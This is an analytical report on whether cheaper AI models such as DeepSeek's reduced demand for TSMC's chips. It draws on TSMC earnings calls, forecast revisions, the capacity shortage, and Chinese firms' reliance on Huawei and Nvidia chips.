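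Huawei is trying to catch up in training too. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, described a project that used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for V4-Pro's post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) states that DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Ascend chips to train its next model, V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, called the plan a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

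Huawei's main bottleneck is production capacity, TrendForce said in April 2026. It cited reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that year, double its 2025 output, and put the newer 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in capability. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones in lower-grade versions.

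### Chinese demand for TSMC-made chips

Chinese developers have therefore kept looking for Nvidia chips, often abroad. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Officials also worry that other companies obtained Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of these purchases are much larger than the training clusters above. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion.

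A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described an aggressive clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot evidently does not think it could quickly replace the chips it uses overseas with Chinese ones.

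Other delays are harder to attribute to chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also blamed steps by OpenAI and Anthropic that made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the output of American ones.

Moonshot's dependence on Nvidia supports Wei's claim about leading-edge silicon, but the new rule could still reduce TSMC's sales. If Washington refuses licences, some of the Chinese demand will move to Huawei and some will go unmet. The short-run effect on TSMC may be small, because other customers can take the wafers as long as capacity for everything related to AI remains "very tight", as Wei described it in October 2025. The larger risk is in the long run, because Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips have more reason to help Huawei improve its own.

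TSMC benefits more when Chinese models are used outside China. V4 is open-weight, and companies that run it outside China usually do so on TSMC-made accelerators. The inference software that DeepSeek released in December supports Nvidia's Blackwell as well as Huawei's Ascend, so an American company that switches to a cheap DeepSeek model may keep using the same Nvidia chips. Huawei has begun to compete outside China too. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud division was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas. DeepSeek has not published how much of its models' use runs on each kind of chip, so the share of demand that reaches TSMC is unknown.

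### Phones and PCs

More efficient models can also run on phones and PCs, whose main processors TSMC often makes. Wei said in January 2025 that customers were adding neural processors, the parts of a chip that run AI models, and that this took 5% to 10% more silicon per device. He did not expect an increase of that size every year. He put more weight on people replacing their phones and PCs sooner to get AI features, and on designers moving to newer processes to fit those features in.

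In July 2025, Wei still reported chips 5% to 10% larger and only mild growth in the number of devices. He told analysts to wait another six months to a year for "an explosion". Smartphones brought in 27% of TSMC's revenue that quarter, so 10% more silicon in every phone, at constant prices, would have added less than 3% to total revenue. On-device AI could also reduce demand for accelerators, because a request that a phone handles itself needs no computing in a data centre.

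## What happened to TSMC's orders and revenue

TSMC issued its forecasts on 16 January 2025, four days before DeepSeek released R1, which makes them a useful baseline. According to *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript*, TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators, which had more than tripled in 2024, to double in 2025 and to grow by a mid-40s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. It expected total revenue to grow by close to a mid-20s percentage in 2025, and by nearly 20% a year over the longer period. It also planned to raise capital expenditure from $29.8 billion to between $38 billion and $42 billion.

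If cheaper models had quickly reduced orders for advanced chips, TSMC would have had to lower these forecasts. It raised them several times instead.

### Forecasts and results

| Earnings call or result | Year | Revenue growth in US dollars | Capital expenditure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 2025 | close to mid-20s % | $38–42 billion |
| July 2025 | 2025 | about 30% | $38–42 billion |
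| October 2025 | 2025 | mid-30s % | $40–42 billion |
| **Result** | **2025** | **35.9%** | **$40.9 billion** |
| January 2026 | 2026 | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April 2026 | 2026 | above 30% | towards $56 billion |
| July 2026 | 2026 | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October 2026 | 2026 | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

The October 2025 figures come from Roadshowing's summary of the call. The 2025 revenue figure of $122 billion comes from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

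Accelerator revenue did less well against its forecast than total revenue did. TSMC put accelerators at close to a mid-teens percentage of revenue in 2024 and a high-teens percentage in 2025. If those phrases mean 14% and 18%, accelerator revenue rose from about $12.6 billion to $22 billion, an increase of roughly 75%. To double, as forecast, it would have had to reach almost 21% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. The increase comes close to 100% only on a generous reading of the two ranges, as 13% and 19%.

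Weaker demand is one possible reason for the shortfall. Others are the US ban on H20 exports, which probably reduced TSMC's orders, and TSMC's shortage of CoWoS capacity, which lasted all year.

On the same estimate, accelerators supplied only about $9 billion of the $32 billion in revenue that TSMC added in 2025. High-performance computing, the broader category that also includes networking chips and processors for ordinary servers, added about $25 billion. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that some of these other chips depended on AI too, because data centres need networking chips to connect their accelerators. AI's contribution to TSMC's growth was therefore somewhere between about $9 billion and $25 billion.

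TSMC nevertheless became more optimistic about revenue from accelerators. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call, the company expected annual growth a little better than the mid-40s in percentage terms. In January 2026 it raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s. Over five years, revenue would grow 6.4-fold at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%. When Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update in July 2026, Wei said growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but declined to give a number.

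TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than the $33.1 billion of a year earlier (TSMC, 2025). The company forecast between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. If it reaches the middle of that range, its revenue for 2026 will be about $176 billion. In January 2025, TSMC had forecast growth of nearly 20% a year. At that rate, its annual revenue would not have reached $176 billion until 2028.

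Wafers made with 5-nanometre and newer processes rose from 52% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and 69% in the third quarter of 2026. This fits Wei's claim about leading-edge silicon, although TSMC uses these processes for phone chips as well as data-centre chips.

Capital expenditure is harder to interpret. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its range. Its highest quarterly spending in that period was $15.7 billion. Part of the higher budget also reflects more expensive equipment. Wei gave inflation in tool prices as the second reason for raising the budget in July, after demand, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Huang had said in January that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more to build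 than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, so the budget has grown faster than the capacity it pays for.

### The shortage of capacity

In April 2025, Wei gave analysts the impression that CoWoS supply would come into balance with demand by 2026. That could mean either that TSMC was catching up or that its customers were ordering less, and investors were nervous about the second possibility. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan brought up the remark in July, Wei replied, "I don't want to use that balance," according to TSMC's transcript. He said his listeners had misunderstood him and that TSMC was trying "to narrow the gap".

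Demand for advanced packaging, which includes CoWoS, still exceeded TSMC's capacity in 2026. Revenue from advanced packaging had grown from roughly $7 billion in 2024, about 8% of TSMC's total, to more than $12 billion in 2025, slightly over 10%. But in July 2026, Wei still described packaging capacity as so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing packaging method, EMIB-T, because customers who had their chips packaged elsewhere could still buy more wafers from TSMC.

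Wafers were scarce too. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has built the amount it planned, but in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) Wei announced three more 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. They could not ease the shortage quickly, since a new factory, Wei said, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

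The shortage makes TSMC's revenue a poor measure of demand, because a company that sells everything it can make reports the same sales whether customers want slightly more or much more. In July 2026, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei would not give a figure but called the gap "very big". If the analysts were right, demand could have fallen by 23% to 33% before TSMC sold fewer of these chips. More efficient models could therefore have reduced demand moderately without reducing TSMC's revenue.

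Investors who sold in January 2025 feared something close to a collapse in demand. A collapse would have shown up in TSMC's orders and revenue, but the shortage had not ended nearly two years later.

### How Wei checked the demand

By January 2026 analysts were asking whether AI spending was a bubble. Hariharan raised the question on the call where TSMC announced a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied. He said that investing that much without care would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

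He had spent three or four months putting the question to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. He said the cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their business and their financial returns. One said that AI had improved its social media software and brought in more customers. He also checked their finances and said the companies were "very rich". He cited as further evidence a 1% or 2% productivity gain from using AI in TSMC's own factories. But he said "I do not know" about whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

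Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether data centres would have enough electricity. Wei had asked a cloud company the same question. The company told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and asked him to worry about silicon from TSMC, which it called the bottleneck. TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no obstacle.

These checks were more thorough than counting orders, but the cloud companies had an interest in getting TSMC to build more factories, because they would benefit from plentiful chips while TSMC paid for any idle capacity. Wei seems to have been well aware of this. In July 2026 he said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". (Several companies can each sincerely plan to win the same business, but they can't all succeed.) He explained that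 chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own estimate instead of adding up theirs. He admitted that TSMC's estimate "might not be correct".

TSMC was also checking the progress of AI data centres, down to their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. These checks would reveal customers hoarding chips, but they can't show whether an installed chip will earn back its cost. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether there would be a dip before then.

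### The argument again in October 2026

On the call of 15 October 2026, Wei returned to his argument about cheaper AI. According to the Chinese transcript that 张 published in *台积电法说会*, he said that open-source (meaning open-weight) models were coming into wider use, and that this would raise efficiency, lower the barrier to using AI and lead to more demand for advanced chips.

Wei's reasoning was almost the same as in April 2025, but this time he did not name DeepSeek or any other developer. He spoke of a lower barrier to using AI rather than to developing it, and he could now cite the spread of open models as already happening. He still gave no figures, so his claim that wider use would increase demand for chips was no better supported than before.

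He also gave the argument less prominence among his reasons for optimism. He started with the move from chatbots to AI assistants and agents, then discussed open-source models, and then turned to demand for accelerators, ordinary processors and networking chips. He said AI companies would need the most advanced manufacturing processes whichever technical approach they chose.

Laura Chen, who asked the first question, listed electricity, financing, memory and packaging as possible limits on AI and asked what TSMC would do if chip production exceeded what the industry could use. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC said that day it had seen no sign of slowing demand. The company said it had considered the cloud companies' budgets and finances, data centre construction and the power supply, and had sent a team to the United States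 to inspect progress. It still estimated that demand exceeded its supply, and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

Wei said he could not tell whether the shortage would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### Other explanations for the growth

TSMC does not break down its growth by cause, and several causes would have raised its sales even if AI had not become cheaper. The timing means DeepSeek could not have contributed much to the 2025 results. TSMC says its customers start working with it at least two to three years before they need the chips. They can change the quantities later, but they had chosen most of the designs they bought in 2025 before R1 existed. Before the selloff, TSMC had also forecast that accelerator revenue would double, and it probably grew by less. Growth in 2026 went well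 beyond the earlier forecasts, so that is the better year in which to look for an effect.

Another possible cause of the growth since 2024 is competition to train better models. An AI company that fears falling behind will buy chips for training whether or not lower prices lead its customers to use AI more. TSMC's accelerator figure combines chips for training and inference, and the company does not publish the split. If training accounts for much of the growth, the growth is weak evidence for Wei's argument, which concerns wider use.

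Demand from agents is harder to classify. In April 2026 Wei said the shift to agents was causing "another step up in the amount of tokens being consumed". By July he also credited them with reviving demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Nearly all CPU designers are TSMC customers, so this was additional business. But agents support his argument only to the extent that people run them because tokens are cheap, rather than because the models have become good enough to finish long tasks.

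In July 2025 and again in January 2026, Wei also mentioned rising demand from "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that governments support for national use. He gave no amount either time. A government that wants its own AI for security reasons may not care much about the price of a token.

Higher prices at TSMC probably explain part of its revenue growth. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.5% to 66.4%. Since revenue rose 41%, those margins imply that production costs rose only about 17%, so output may have grown much less than revenue. Higher prices for newer wafers would produce that pattern, but so would fuller factories, cost savings and a weaker Taiwan dollar. Huang credited those last three factors when the margin jumped in early 2026.

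In July 2026, Wei rejected a sudden large price rise, saying that customers could not survive one. By October he was describing wafer prices as flexible, depending on the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in TSMC's supply chain said the company had become more explicit about its bargaining power. Higher prices make revenue growth weaker evidence that AI companies are using more silicon. They are still a sign of strong demand, because customers with too many chips would refuse to pay them.

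The last rival explanation is that customers are buying chips well before they earn the revenue that is supposed to pay for them. In that case, TSMC's sales reflect what cloud companies expect people to do with AI, and that expectation may be wrong. Wei's checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. His best evidence was the cloud companies' financial strength, which investors had begun to doubt by the autumn of 2026.

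### The fall in chip stocks

TSMC announced a record quarterly profit on 15 October, which *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributed to strong global demand for AI. Taiwan's stock index fell 1,655 points the same day (陳, *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？*, 2026). TSMC's shares fell too (Deutscher, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, 2026). Shares in Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, Tokyo Electron and Kioxia also dropped sharply.

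Park attributed the selling to calls to slow the development of AI and to investors' doubts that AI companies would earn enough on their data centres or find the money to keep building them. Park said rising interest rates had added to those doubts, and higher US inflation had raised fears of further rate increases.

The midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast was about 6% above the market's estimate of $50.35 billion, according to 张.

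In January 2025, investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. In October 2026, they doubted that TSMC's customers would earn enough from the chips, or find the money to keep buying them. 박 did not list more efficient models among the reasons. Cheaper AI could still be part of the problem, because falling token prices can leave AI companies with less money for chips. They might then order fewer chips even while people use more AI, a possibility that Wei's argument leaves out.
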